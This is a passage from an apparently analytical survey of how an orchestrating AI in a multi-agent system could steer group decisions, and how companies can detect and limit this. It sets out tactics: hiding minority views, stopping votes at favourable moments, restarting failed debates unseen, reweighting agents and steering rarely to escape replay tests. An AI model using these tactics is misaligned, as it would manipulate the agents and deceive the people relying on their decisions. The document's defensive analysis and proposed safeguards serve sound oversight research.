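The model has no orchestrator, but we can add one. Suppose every agent states its view honestly, and the orchestrator replaces a share *h* of the correct minority's statements with statements from the majority. Let *r* be the chance that an agent that reconsiders ends up with the right answer. Wrong agents then convert at a rate proportional to (1 − *h*)*r*, while correct agents, who see almost nothing but disagreement, give up their answer at a rate proportional to 1 − *r*. The minority grows only if

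*h* < 2 − 1/*r*

The illustration sets *r* at 0.8, so the orchestrator would have to hide more than 75% of the minority's statements to stop the group from correcting itself. The model assumes a large group with time to converge. In a group of nine, less suppression might be enough to prevent recovery, because hiding one or two agents can remove the whole minority.

Mansuri and colleagues tested their model on nine language models and found that discussion helped less as withholding rose above the threshold. They also controlled the withholding rate directly in four of the language models. When they made agents repeat the majority's answer whenever they disagreed with it, the benefit of discussion almost vanished. This is their closest experiment to an orchestrator that deletes dissent. Preventing all withholding increased the benefit only for GPT-4o mini. The other three, including Gemini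 3.8 Flash, already gave the same answers in public as in private and had gained little from discussion.

Full relaying doesn't guarantee that agents will share all their evidence either. The reasoning models in these tests often disagreed openly, but they shared the facts that supported their own answer and left out facts that contradicted it.

### Language models as facilitators of human groups

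Two experiments gave a language model some of an orchestrator's influence over groups of people. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) gave 281 groups of five a hidden profile task. Each group chose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. All 30 facts together favoured Eldoron, but the facts each person received favoured Myloria. Some groups had no facilitator, some saw a single reminder to share information, and others had a human or GPT-4o facilitator.

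GPT-4o had no facts about the cities. It wrote to the group every 90 seconds, encouraging everyone to contribute and keeping track of the pros and cons. Its groups mentioned 2.9 more facts on average than groups without a facilitator. It addressed a particular person in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for human facilitators, which may be how it drew out the quieter members.

Yet the groups didn't choose better. Eldoron won in 23% of groups with GPT-4o and 31% of groups with no facilitator, a difference that was not statistically significant. If the GPT-4o groups had added up the pros and cons of the facts they mentioned, 63% would have picked Eldoron. The facilitator influenced which facts people raised but not how they used them. Groups seemed to give more weight to facts about Myloria, which looked best to everyone at the start. An orchestrator that can only prompt people to speak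 may have limited control over a decision when members begin with a strong shared preference.

Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, found that LLM facilitation influenced the outcome of group discussions. In two studies, 879 people in groups of three discussed how to divide real money among charities. The second study compared groups with no facilitator, a facilitator that mainly summarised, and one that intervened when it detected problems such as premature agreement. Both facilitators ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

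Neither facilitator significantly changed how closely the members agreed, but both changed where some of the money went. The Global Fund for Women's share was 3.8 percentage points lower with the summarising facilitator and 5.5 points lower with the other. Parisi and colleagues concluded from the transcripts that facilitators often repeated unusual proposals when summing up the discussion, which made those proposals more prominent and perhaps more respectable. They had not planned this analysis in advance, and the transcripts can't prove that repetition caused the shift.

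The facilitators had no instructions to favour or oppose any charity, so they influenced the decision without aiming for a particular outcome. They also couldn't hide anything, because the members read one another's messages directly. An orchestrator that has a goal and whose summaries replace the original messages could probably shift a decision further.

The participants preferred discussions with a facilitator, often because they felt that these included everyone, although members' shares of the conversation were no more equal than without one. Likewise, if agents or their users like a tidy summary, that is poor evidence that the summary is fair.

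### Summaries that remove errors

Passing on everything word for word costs more to process, and it also spreads the agents' mistakes and repetition, some of which an honest summariser can filter out. Short messages don't have to lose much. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) found that a single compact message could work as well as a series of questions and replies, and that models sometimes failed to use a message even when it contained everything they needed.

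*Separate the Wheat from the Chaff* (2025) describes a critic that merges answers with the same meaning and then looks for misleading ones. This prevents a popular error from gaining weight through repetition. But merging also removes the number of agents behind each answer, so an 8–1 split can look like one answer against another. The critic lists which answers were duplicates, but whoever relays the results decides whether the next reader sees that list.

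Filtering can also protect a group from an attacker. In *Goal-Aware Identification and Rectification of Misinformation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Mi and colleagues (2025) planted plausible false claims in one agent's instructions or tools, or in a shared database, which lowered the group's task success rate from 87.5% to 67.7%. They then added a corrective agent that reads messages on the most important channels, works out what a false claim is meant to achieve and corrects it before it spreads. This reduced the influence of the false claims by about 28% and improved the success rate by about 10%.

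A filter can also fail, as when the orchestrator in MADBench accepted its agents' advice to pay a planted bill. The corrective agent needs permission to rewrite other agents' messages, so an attacker who took it over could alter true claims in those messages.

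## Choosing when the discussion ends

An orchestrator that passes on every answer in full may still decide when to end the discussion and count the votes. In the server case, support for the patch might rise and fall as the nine agents talk, and the orchestrator could close the discussion just after a rise.

According to *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (2026), current debate systems run for a fixed number of rounds and may end early under a preset rule, such as a majority vote or a judge's assessment. Other designs let a model decide when to stop, such as the manager in Microsoft's Magentic pattern. *Meta-Moderator* (2026) trains a moderator that ends the debate and gives the final answer.

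### Nine coin flips

Suppose the nine agents vote one at a time between patching and rolling back, and each vote is an independent, fair coin flip. There are 2⁹ = 512 equally likely sequences of votes. If all nine votes count, the patch wins in 256 of them, or 50%.

Now suppose the orchestrator wants the patch and may close the vote whenever the patch is ahead. It succeeds in every sequence where the patch leads at any point, including those where the patch would have lost the full count:

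1. In 256 sequences the patch finishes ahead, so it must have led at some point.
2. In other sequences the patch leads for a while but finishes behind. To count these, take one of them and reverse every vote after the patch first goes one ahead. The patch now finishes at least three ahead, with six or more of the nine votes. The reversal also works in the other direction, so the two kinds of sequence are equally numerous. There are 84 + 36 + 9 + 1 = 130 sequences with six, seven, eight or nine votes for the patch.

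The total is 386 of 512, or 75.4%. In half of all sequences, however, the orchestrator would close the vote after only one agent had spoken, which would look strange. Suppose the rules require at least three votes. After three votes, the patch leads in half the sequences, again 256. In three of the eight openings it trails 2–1, and by the same reversal argument it takes the lead in 29 of the 64 ways the other six votes can fall. In one opening it trails 3–0 and takes the lead in 8 of the 64. The total falls to 256 + 3 × 29 + 8 = 351, or 68.6%.

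| Votes required before closing | Chance that the patch wins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 75.4% |
| 3 | 68.6% |
| 5 | 62.7% |
| 7 | 56.8% |
| 9 | 50.0% |

### When an early stop changes nothing

Stopping a vote early is harmless if the remaining votes could not change the result. *EMS* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses this to save computing time. Its system puts a question to up to nine different models, starting with those that have most often agreed with the final decision on similar questions. It stops when the runner-up could not catch up even with every remaining vote. Five votes for the same answer are enough, because the other four models can't outvote them, but a 4–2 lead is not, because the last three votes could turn it into a 5–4 loss.

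On five benchmarks, the system consulted 5.84 of the nine models on average and matched the 87.0% average accuracy of a full vote. If this stopping rule governed the coin flips, the patch would win exactly 50% of the time, because every early result would match the full count. An orchestrator that stops at its own discretion gains only when the early result would differ from the full count, such as when it stops at a 3–2 lead that the last four agents would have overturned.

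The guarantee also requires that the agents answer independently and don't revise their answers. In a debate, the four agents who haven't spoken might still find an error that changes the first five's minds. In the cascade example, where later speakers copied the first two, five matching votes would reflect only two agents' logs. Stopping there wouldn't change the count, but it would make the result look better supported than it was.

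### Opinion that drifts without direction

When all nine agents vote again after each round, the orchestrator can steer the result by choosing which round's vote counts, without excluding anyone. Its power depends on how the agents' opinions change between rounds.

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) models a debate in which each agent gives every possible answer a weight. The agent picks an answer at random in proportion to the weights, reads everyone's answers, including its own, and adds one to an answer's weight each time it appears. Suppose nine agents each start with a weight of 4 on patching and 6 on rolling back, so each has a 40% chance of choosing the patch. On average, 3.6 of the nine answers will favour the patch, which brings each agent's weights to 7.6 and 11.4 and leaves its chance of choosing the patch at 40%.

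Support for an answer will rise or fall in a particular debate, but nobody can predict which. Mathematicians call such a quantity a martingale, meaning that its expected next value is its current value, whatever has happened so far. The result holds for an agent if the agents it reads favour the answer, on average, as much as it does. Choi and colleagues apply it to the correct answer, but the same arithmetic works for any answer, including one an orchestrator prefers.

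They compared the model with debates among five copies of a small language model on seven benchmarks. The agents' average accuracy stayed almost flat from round to round, as the model predicts, but it would also stay flat if no agent ever changed its mind. An orchestrator could exploit the agents' opinions only if they change during the debate, and a flat average doesn't show whether they do.

### How much the choice of moment can add

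Suppose support for the patch starts at 0.4 and moves as a martingale, and the group adopts the patch if support is at least 0.5 when the discussion ends. If the discussion always ran until everyone agreed, support would finish at either 0 or 1. Its expected value would still be 0.4, so the group would adopt the patch 40% of the time.

An orchestrator that chooses when to stop can do better, but only up to a limit. By a result called the optional stopping theorem, no rule for stopping can change the average final value of a martingale that stays between 0 and 1, as long as the rule uses only what has happened so far. Let *P* be the chance of adoption. Support is at least 0.5 in the discussions that end in adoption and at least 0 in the rest, so

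0.4 ≥ 0.5 × *P* + 0 × (1 − *P*)

and *P* can be at most 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. In general, if support starts at *x* and adoption requires *a*, the limit is *x*/*a*.

The orchestrator achieves the full 80% only if every success ends at exactly 0.5 and every failure at 0. Support must therefore move in steps small enough not to overshoot 0.5, and the orchestrator must be free to continue the discussion until support for the patch reaches 0.5 or 0. If four of nine agents support the patch at the start and five votes are needed, the limit is (4/9)/(5/9), which is also 80%. If six votes were needed, it would be 67%.

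A deadline lowers the figure. Suppose one agent changes sides in each round and is equally likely to move towards or away from the patch, which starts with four supporters. If the debate always runs for five rounds, the patch ends with a majority in 50% of debates. If the orchestrator can stop after any of those rounds, it can end with a majority for the patch in 68.8% of debates.

The 80% limit would hold even if the orchestrator could foresee the discussion, because the patch can win only if support reaches 0.5 at some point, and that happens in at most 80% of discussions.

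### Influence without secrets

Brocas and Carrillo (2007), in *Influence through ignorance*, analyse this kind of power in committees. In their model, from an earlier version called *A Theory of Influence* (2005), a leader can keep gathering evidence at no cost but must share all of it. Someone else makes the decision, and the leader controls only when the gathering stops. Brocas and Carrillo give the example of a chair who can ask for another reference letter for a job candidate or call the vote.

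In the server case, suppose the agents initially think the patch is 40% likely to be right and will choose it if their estimate reaches 50%. The orchestrator can either have the agents examine another log together or call the vote. If they examined enough logs to be certain, they would choose the patch only when it was right, which is 40% of the time. If the orchestrator instead calls the vote as soon as their estimate reaches 50%, they always choose the patch when it is right. When it is wrong, misleading early evidence still raises their estimate to 50% two-thirds of the time. The overall probability that they choose the patch is therefore 0.4 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.8, the same limit as before.

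Being suspicious doesn't protect the agents in this model, because the orchestrator knows nothing they don't, so its decision to stop gives them no information about the patch. If it had read a log and kept it secret, they could infer that the log probably counted against the patch. Refusing to look at the evidence wouldn't leave them better off either. An orchestrator that reads the agents' answers before relaying them does have private knowledge, so a sudden stop should make the agents more suspicious.

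The orchestrator gains from choosing when to stop because the company's decision changes abruptly at a threshold. If the company instead installed the patch on a share of its servers equal to the agents' belief, the average share would be 40% no matter when the orchestrator stopped the discussion.

The leader has less power when others can look for themselves. Brocas and Carrillo consider a decision-maker who can pay to learn the truth. In one case covered by their formulas, the decision-maker starts out 40% confident that the leader's option is right and must be 67% confident to choose it, and the leader succeeds 60% of the time. If learning the truth costs 30% of what the safe alternative is worth, the leader has to continue the discussion until confidence reaches 80%, and the success rate falls to 50%. As the cost approaches zero, the rate falls to 40% and the leader's advantage disappears.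 USC, the researchers' university, reports that competition between sources of information also weakens the effect and can sometimes remove it. Agents that can open the server logs without asking the orchestrator would have some of this protection.

### What breaks the 80% limit

The limit assumes that support does not tend to rise or fall. If the patch is a mistake and the agents tend to correct mistakes, support will fall on average and the orchestrator will do worse. If support tends to rise, the limit no longer applies.

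Evidence on whether further rounds improve answers differs between models. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, found no improvement across rounds with Qwen2.5-3B, which fits a martingale (no expected change from one round to the next), but a lasting gain with the newer Qwen3-4B. Designers can also create a drift towards the truth. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that this happens in the mathematical model if agents give more weight to confident answers and those answers are more likely to be correct. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) produces a similar drift by training agents to criticise what they read.

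An orchestrator could make the group drift towards the option it prefers. In one experiment, Choi and colleagues stopped updating an agent once it had given the correct answer and reused that answer in every later round. After five rounds, average accuracy was 83%, compared with about 71% in the ordinary debate. The researchers needed the answer key to do this, but an orchestrator would only need to know which answer it wanted. It could stop consulting agents once they supported the patch and keep asking the others to reconsider. Slanted summaries or a chosen speaking order might also increase support, so an orchestrator that combines these with control over when the discussion ends isn't limited to the 80%.

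The limit also fails when votes vary randomly, as they can when language models give different answers to the same question. Suppose each of the nine agents has a 40% chance of voting for the patch in every vote, independently of the other agents and of earlier votes. A single vote then produces a majority for the patch 26.7% of the time. If the orchestrator can hold up to ten votes and choose which one counts, it gets a majority at least once with probability 1 − 0.733¹⁰, or about 95%. The vote totals are not a martingale, because after an unusually high count the next one will probably be lower.

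Restarting the whole debate has a similar effect. An orchestrator that succeeds 80% of the time raises its chance of success to 1 − 0.2² = 96% if it can discard one failed debate and start again with the original opinions. A reviewer would need to know about the discarded debate, because the log of the final one would show nothing unusual.

### Agents that settle early

All of these calculations matter only if the agents change their answers during the discussion, since otherwise every stopping time gives the same result. In the experiments on speaking order, some newer models kept their original answer more than 90% of the time.

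*12 Angry AI Agents* (Ersoz, 2026) had twelve agents play the jurors in the film *12 Angry Men*. In most runs they began 11–1 for a guilty verdict, and they voted after every twelve turns. With GPT-4o, an average of one vote or fewer changed per run, so an orchestrator would nearly always have found the same large majority whenever it ended the discussion. Llama-4-Scout averaged two vote changes per run under the standard instructions and six when told to keep an open mind. Each average covers only three runs.

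Even when agents change their minds, they may soon stop. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) tested three open models of up to about ten billion parameters, having three copies of the same model debate for twelve rounds. By the twelfth round, 94–99% of the groups that had disagreed at the start were unanimous, and few agents were still changing their answers. When the agents reconsidered the question alone for the same number of rounds, about 36% of groups became unanimous. An orchestrator would therefore have most of its opportunities to steer the group in the first few rounds.

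The initial majority also tends to win. In shorter debates that began with a 2–1 split and became unanimous within three rounds, the group settled on the majority's answer in 73–83% of cases. If opinion drifted randomly until all three agreed, the figure would be 67%. The two figures are hard to compare because the first covers only debates that became unanimous within three rounds, and a majority of two can get there sooner, since it needs to convert only one agent. The figures also don't show how often the leading answer changed during a debate, and an orchestrator would need such changes to influence the result by choosing when to stop.

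### Keeping the discussion going

An orchestrator can also prolong a discussion that is going against the outcome it wants. In the coin-flip example, suppose it accepts every win for the patch but responds to a 5–4 defeat by asking two more agents to vote, on the grounds that the result was close. The patch loses 5–4 in 24.6% of cases, and in a quarter of those both new agents vote for it, turning the defeat into a 6–5 win. This raises the patch's overall chance of winning from 50% to 56.2%. An honest orchestrator could also consult more agents after a close vote, but it would do so after 5–4 wins as well as defeats.

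If the orchestrator can keep adding voters and stop whenever its preferred option is ahead, its chance of getting that option rises to 84.5% with up to 25 votes and 92.0% with up to 99. The chance approaches 100% as the limit is raised further. In the example of drifting opinion it stopped at 80%, because an option with no supporters left may never be revived. Here each vote is a coin flip, so the preferred option can always recover from a bad run.

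An orchestrator whose preferred answer is already ahead might continue the discussion to make a narrow win look decisive. In debates run by Batra and colleagues, more rounds turned most disagreements into unanimity without adding much independent support. On questions that had divided the agents, they estimate that three agents were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 when the agents reconsidered alone. After three rounds, debate had also produced unanimous wrong answers 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often than separate reflection. A company may trust a 3–0 vote more than a 2–1 vote, although the extra agreement could come from the length of the discussion.

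Longer debates can also reduce accuracy. Choi and colleagues tested five Qwen2.5-7B agents that all read one another's answers. Average accuracy after the final vote was 73.8% with two rounds, 71.1% with three and 70.5% with five, compared with 76.9% for a vote before any debate. Much of the decline came from arithmetic and formal logic, while accuracy on everyday reasoning barely changed.

If a decision has to be unanimous, ending the discussion early favours the outcome that applies when the group fails to agree. Ersoz's program declared a hung jury after three votes in a row with no changes, and 17 of the 18 runs ended that way. The exception was a Llama-4-Scout jury that started without assigned votes and agreed to acquit after 64 turns. A 60-turn limit would have resulted in a hung jury there too. An orchestrator therefore has a reason to declare a deadlock early if it prefers that outcome,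 and to wait if it wants a verdict.

### Stopping at agreement

A preset stopping rule means the orchestrator doesn't choose when the discussion ends, but the rule may still end it at a bad time. A common rule ends the debate when all the agents agree. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this rule in *From Debate to Decision*. Their three agents, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B, debated multiple-choice questions from eight subjects for up to four rounds.

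Debates that reached agreement did so on average between round 1.36 and round 1.81, depending on the subject. The agents first answer independently in round 1, so many debates ended before any agent had read another's reasoning. When the agents agreed before the final round, their answer was wrong 17.4% of the time in engineering and 32.1% of the time in law. More discussion didn't reliably help. Of the debates that began with disagreement, 23.9% ended with all three agents giving the same wrong answer in the fourth round.

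Wang and colleagues compared this rule with a more cautious one. Each agent states how likely it thinks each option is, and the system averages these estimates. It then uses a cut-off to list the plausible options. The cut-off is chosen on questions with known answers, so that the list should contain the right answer at least 95% of the time. The system acts only if the list has one option, and otherwise sends the list to a person.

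| Subject | Questions settled by agreement | Correct when stopped early | Questions settled by the cautious rule | Correct when stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 90.1% | 82.6% | 52.6% | 95.5% |
| Law | 87.7% | 67.9% | 6.2% | 90.0% |
| Mathematics | 97.8% | 94.9% | 98.2% | 94.6% |

The cautious rule is more accurate in engineering and law mainly because it leaves difficult questions to people. Simpler cut-offs based on the average probability caught about 80% of the wrong unanimous answers, compared with 81.9% for the cautious rule.

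The 95% guarantee applies only to a round chosen in advance. It doesn't cover a system that checks after every round and acts the first time a single option is left, which is how Wang and colleagues obtained the accuracy figures in the table. As with the coin flips, each extra check is another chance for a misleading result to end the discussion. An automatic rule can therefore stop on a misleading result even when nobody is trying to steer the group.

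### Tests designed for repeated checking

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test is a statistical method that allows for repeated checks. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Morandi, 2026) applies it to scores from a judge model, which rates the agents' agreement from 0 to 1 after each round. The test divides the likelihood of that score if the agents have converged by its likelihood if they haven't, then multiplies the ratios from all the rounds so far. It stops when the combined ratio reaches 19 to 1 in either direction, which limits each kind of error to about 5%, or when the debate reaches a maximum number of rounds.

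In Morandi's worked example, a score of 0.85 is about 110 times as likely if the agents have converged as if they haven't, so the debate ends at once. The debate also ends at a score of 0.20, but with the finding that the agents haven't converged. A score near 0.55 is about equally likely either way, so the debate continues.

The 5% limit assumes that scores from different rounds are independent. Debates violate this assumption because agents remember earlier rounds, but in simulations with strongly correlated scores, error rates rose only to about 7%.

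Morandi then ran the test on debates among GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On school mathematics problems, the debates stopped after 1.01 rounds on average and reached the right answer 97.0% of the time. Five-round debates were right 99.0% of the time but needed almost four times as many model calls. On the multiple-choice questions in MMLU, 99.5% of debates ran to the maximum of eight rounds. The judge gave similar scores whether the agents had agreed on a right answer or a wrong one, so its scores contained almost no useful evidence.

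*Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (2026) instead bases the decision to stop on how reliable similar debates have been. Its system acts once a cautious estimate of reliability is high enough, and passes the question to a person if that hasn't happened by the last round. This limits the chance of acting on a wrong answer, provided the earlier debates are a good guide to the current one.

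Fixing such a rule in advance gives the orchestrator less control over when the discussion ends, but someone still has to supply the numbers that the rule uses. If the orchestrator is also the judge in Morandi's test, it can end a debate with a score of 0.85 or prolong it with a score of 0.55. A confidence estimate can also prevent the discussion from starting. Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, describe a leader agent that answers first and consults another agent only if the probabilities behind its own answer suggest doubt. This saves much computation, but if the leader is confident in a wrong answer, no other agent has a chance to correct it.

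## Detecting steering and limiting the orchestrator's choices

An honest orchestrator also has to choose speakers and decide when to stop, and it may treat agents unequally to save money or get a better answer. *Position* (Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues, 2026) recommends that orchestrators make these choices by Bayesian reasoning. The orchestrator keeps a probability for each possible answer, updates these probabilities after every message, and consults another agent only if the expected benefit exceeds the cost.

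In one of their examples, agents look for the cause of an outage. After a message *z* from one agent, the orchestrator updates the probability *r* of each cause *h*:

new *r*(*h*) ∝ old *r*(*h*) × *p*(*z* | *h*)^α

Here *p*(*z* | *h*) is how likely the message would be if *h* were the cause, and α is a weight for the agent's reliability. The symbol ∝ means the orchestrator rescales the results to add up to 1.

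Suppose the payment server's fault has three equally likely causes: the update, the database or the bank's network. The first agent blames the update, and such a message is four times as likely if the update is the cause as if it isn't. With α at 1, the probability that the update is the cause rises from 33% to 67%. A second such message raises it to 89%. If the user set a threshold of 85%, the orchestrator stops there, and seven of the nine agents never speak. An orchestrator that closed the discussion because it liked the first two reports would leave much the same log, so one odd choice is only weak evidence of steering.

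An orchestrator can also steer the group by changing how much weight each agent's evidence gets. In the earlier example, where four agents' logs supported the patch and five counted against it, all the evidence together made it 33% likely that the patch was right. Halving the weight of the five agents on the opposing side raises that to 74%. Papamarkou and colleagues want the weights to come from each agent's past performance, and they want systems to log beliefs and decisions. A reviewer could then recompute both, which is harder when a model picks speakers by reading the conversation. Their paper argues for this design but doesn't test it.

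### The replay test

A company can learn more by comparing its decisions with what would have happened under other orders and closing times. A replay test has four steps:

1. Before each decision, a program that the orchestrator can't alter saves everything the agents start with, including the question, their instructions, the files and the model versions.
2. Afterwards, the program reruns the discussion several times without the orchestrator. It draws the speaking order, the order of answers in each list, the order of votes and the closing time at random, within the limits that the orchestrator had.
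3. For each decision, the company notes what share of the replays ended in each option.
4. Over many decisions, it compares how often an option actually won with how often it won in the replays.

Suppose the replays favour the patch half the time in each of 40 decisions, but the company actually ended up patching in 30 of them. If the orchestrator's choices favoured the patch no more than random ones do, the chance of 30 or more patches would be

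*P*(*X* ≥ 30) = [C(40, 30) + C(40, 31) + … + C(40, 40)] / 2⁴⁰ ≈ 0.0011

or about 0.1%. When the share *pᵢ* differs between decisions, the expected number of patches is the sum of the *pᵢ*, and the variance is the sum of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*).

The replays also measure order sensitivity, which is how often the group's decision changes when only the order of speaking, listing or voting changes. A language model can answer the same input differently each time, so the company needs a second set of replays that keep the original order. If the decision changes in 10% of replays with the original order and 30% of those with random orders, order accounts for roughly 20 of those 30 percentage points. Xu and colleagues in effect ran a replay test with two orders when they moved the strong agent from last place to first.

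Each replay takes as many responses as the original discussion. With nine agents and two rounds of revision, replaying 40 decisions 20 times each would take 21,600 responses. The number of decisions matters more to the test than the number of replays per decision. Using only five replays per decision would reduce the total to 5,400 responses and raise the chance of seeing 30 patches without steering only from about 0.1% to about 0.3%.

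Weak steering is hard to detect. Suppose the company accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. If an orchestrator raises the patch's share from 50% to 80%, the company can catch it about 80% of the time with fewer than 20 decisions. Catching a rise to 70% equally often takes about 40 decisions, and a rise to 60% takes about 150. An orchestrator that steers only one important decision a year would almost certainly go undetected.

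### What a positive result would mean

A gap between actual outcomes and replays shows that the orchestrator's choices mattered, but not that it meant to favour an option. A good orchestrator should get better decisions than random orders do. If the patch was the right answer in most of the 40 decisions, an orchestrator that quickly found the best-informed agents would also have led the group to choose the patch more often than in the replays.

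To tell these explanations apart, a company can check whether the orchestrator also favoured the patch in cases where the patch later proved to be wrong. It can also run the replays under the orchestrator's declared policy instead of random choices. A Bayesian orchestrator that follows its own formula should match those replays, even if its decisions share a pattern.

The reviewer also has to name the suspicious option before looking at the results. If they test 20 unrelated patterns, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

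Changes to the models can also produce a false alarm. Zhou and Chan (2026) warn in *ORCH* that the answers of provider-hosted models may drift after an update, even with a fixed random seed and a temperature of zero. A replay three months later might therefore differ because the provider changed the model. Agents that can send emails or change servers need to be replayed in a sealed copy of their environment, or each replay would send the emails or change the servers again.

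The test also covers only the choices the program redraws. If the orchestrator left an option off the list, it will be missing from every replay too. To test the summaries, the company would have to give the original messages to a second summariser and compare the outcomes.

### Seven limits on the orchestrator

A company can also take choices away from the orchestrator, which doesn't require any judgement about its motives.

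| Defence | Power it removes | Power it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private first answers | Shaping first answers through turn order | Agenda, later rounds, summaries, closing time | An extra response from each agent |
| Random order, drawn after the answers are fixed | Choosing who comes first and last | Agenda, summaries, closing time | The group may lose a more informative order |
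| Ranked ballots | Choosing the order of votes | Choosing the options | Agents must rank every option |
| Stopping rule fixed in advance | Choosing a favourable moment | Supplying the numbers the rule uses, restarting | Some discussions run too long or end too soon |
| Access to original messages | Hiding or slanting arguments | Deciding what is easy to notice | Much more text to read |
| Vote count outside the orchestrator | Override, and discretion as a judge | Every choice made before the vote | No judge to reject a popular error |
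| Several orchestrators | Lasting control by one of them | Any bias they share | Up to one full discussion for each |

These defences work better together. For example, private first answers protect the group better if the orchestrator doesn't collect them. A separate program should do that, draw the speaking order and then release all the answers at once. If the orchestrator knew the order earlier, it could tailor its instructions, such as by asking the first speaker to look for evidence in favour of the patch.

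The program must also draw the order only once. In the cascade example, an option with four supporters out of nine wins 28% of the time when the speaking order is random. If the orchestrator can see who supports the patch and request up to five draws, it will find a winning order about 80% of the time. Every draw should therefore go into a log that the orchestrator can't edit.

Even if the order is drawn honestly, the result depends partly on luck, since the evidence in that example counts against the patch. A company could run an important discussion in two different orders and pass the decision to a person if the results differ. For lists of finished answers, it takes less work to give each reader a different order, so that no answer comes last for everyone.

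Zhou and Chan tried a form of shuffling in their own system, described below, by having the model that gives the final answer produce two samples for each question with the options shuffled. On MMLU-Pro, the average time per question rose from 19.6 to 89.5 seconds, while accuracy fell from 75.3% to 74.0%. Since they added the extra samples and the shuffling together, the figures don't show how much either one alone affected time or accuracy.

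The stopping rule must be fixed before the question arrives, or the orchestrator can pick one that suits the case. Requiring a minimum number of votes also helps, but neither measure stops the orchestrator from restarting a run. The program should therefore number each run before it starts and keep records of unfinished and discarded runs.

### Original messages and their sources

An agent that can open the original messages can check a summary against them, but reading them all would undo most of the reading the summary saves. Sending every agent the same summary and letting each one confirm that its own main reason is there takes less reading. An agent whose reason is missing could add a sentence. This procedure would have repaired both slanted summaries in the earlier example, each of which left out four agents' reasons, and would have stopped the orchestrator from sending different versions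 to different readers.

Agents also need to know where a message came from. Trail of Bits' *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* recommends labelling each message with its source and adding to the label as the message passes through the system. A program independent of the language models can then block forbidden steps, such as running code directly in response to text from a web page. Labels on a summary would show which agents' messages went into it.

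The orchestrator can't alter a digitally signed message without breaking the signature, but it can still withhold the message. If each agent's messages are numbered, a reader who receives the first, second and fourth knows that one is missing. If the orchestrator hides everything an agent wrote, the others need a list of the group's members to notice. None of these measures shows whether the orchestrator gave each argument as much space as a fair reader would have.

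Trail of Bits also advises developers to place security controls in the orchestration layer instead of in individual agents, because an attacker can trick a single agent into misreporting whether something is safe. This makes sense if the orchestrator is trustworthy. If it might not be, the developer can split the layer into a small, fixed program that holds the ballots, draws the turn order at random, ends the discussion and checks the sources, and a language model that handles the tasks that need judgement.

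### More than one orchestrator

Suppose discussions end in the patch 50% of the time under an honest orchestrator and 80% of the time under a compromised one. The company has several orchestrators and doesn't know that one of them is compromised. If their results are independent, the arrangements compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Patch | Roll back | No agreement | Discussions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
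| Compromised orchestrator alone | 80% | 20% | – | 1 |
| One of three, picked at random | 60% | 40% | – | 1 |
| Majority of three | 65% | 35% | – | 3 |
| Two that must agree | 40% | 10% | 50% | 2 |

Taking the majority vote of three orchestrators does worse than picking one at random and costs three times as much. The two honest orchestrators reach different results half the time, and the compromised one then has the deciding vote. Requiring two to agree halves the number of patches because half of the decisions go to a person instead, but 80% of the decisions that go through are still patches.

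Picking the orchestrator for each question at random also lets the company compare the orchestrators' records without any replays, because the questions each one handles should be similar on average. An orchestrator that produces far more patches than the others deserves a closer look. The comparison won't help if all the orchestrators run on the same model or follow the same operator's instructions, because they would probably share a bias.

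Switching orchestrators mid-discussion would also disrupt plans that take several steps, such as the series of proposals that led nine agents from waiting to a full rollback. But each new orchestrator would need a summary of the discussion so far, which the previous one might write.

### Why no voting rule ends all manipulation

Ranked ballots stop the orchestrator from exploiting the order of votes, because a program can use a single set of ballots to compare every pair of options and pick the Condorcet winner, the option that beats each of the others head to head. If majority preferences form a cycle, the program needs another rule, such as a lottery, and the company should choose that rule in advance.

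Ranked ballots do not guarantee honest votes, however. The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved this separately in the 1970s. Their theorem covers any voting rule that uses rankings to pick a single winner without using chance, allows at least three possible winners and accepts every ranking. Under such a rule, either one voter always gets its favourite among the possible winners, or some voter can sometimes gain by misreporting its ranking.

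The earlier group in which the patch was a compromise provides an example. Four agents rank the options roll back, patch, wait; four rank them wait, patch, roll back; and one ranks them patch, roll back, wait. If a first place earns two points and a second place one, the patch wins with 10 points, ahead of rolling back with 9 and waiting with 8. If one of the first four agents falsely ranks the patch last, all three options have 9 points, and if ties go to rolling back, that agent gets its first choice. But if two of the four do this, waiting wins with 10 points, and both get their last choice.

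The reason is easiest to see with two agents. Suppose a rule ensured that neither could ever gain by lying. Each ballot from the first agent leaves the second a menu of outcomes it can bring about, and the second must always get its favourite from that menu. The menu always includes the first agent's favourite.

Suppose the first agent ranks waiting first, rolling back second and patching third, and the menu contains waiting and patching but not rolling back. The second agent ranks rolling back first, patching second and waiting third, so it gets the patch. If the first agent had pretended to prefer rolling back, both ballots would have ranked it first and the rule would have chosen it. The first agent prefers that to the patch, so it gains by lying. If lying can never help, a menu can therefore contain only one option or all of them. The full proof shows that the menu must be of the same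 kind for every ballot the first agent could cast. If it always has one option, the first agent decides everything, and if it always has all of them, the second does.

The theorem is about voters who misreport their preferences, so it doesn't prove that an orchestrator can always steer the group. But to gain by lying, an agent usually needs to know something about the other ballots, and an orchestrator could give that information to the agents it wants to help. This is another reason to keep ballots sealed until the count.

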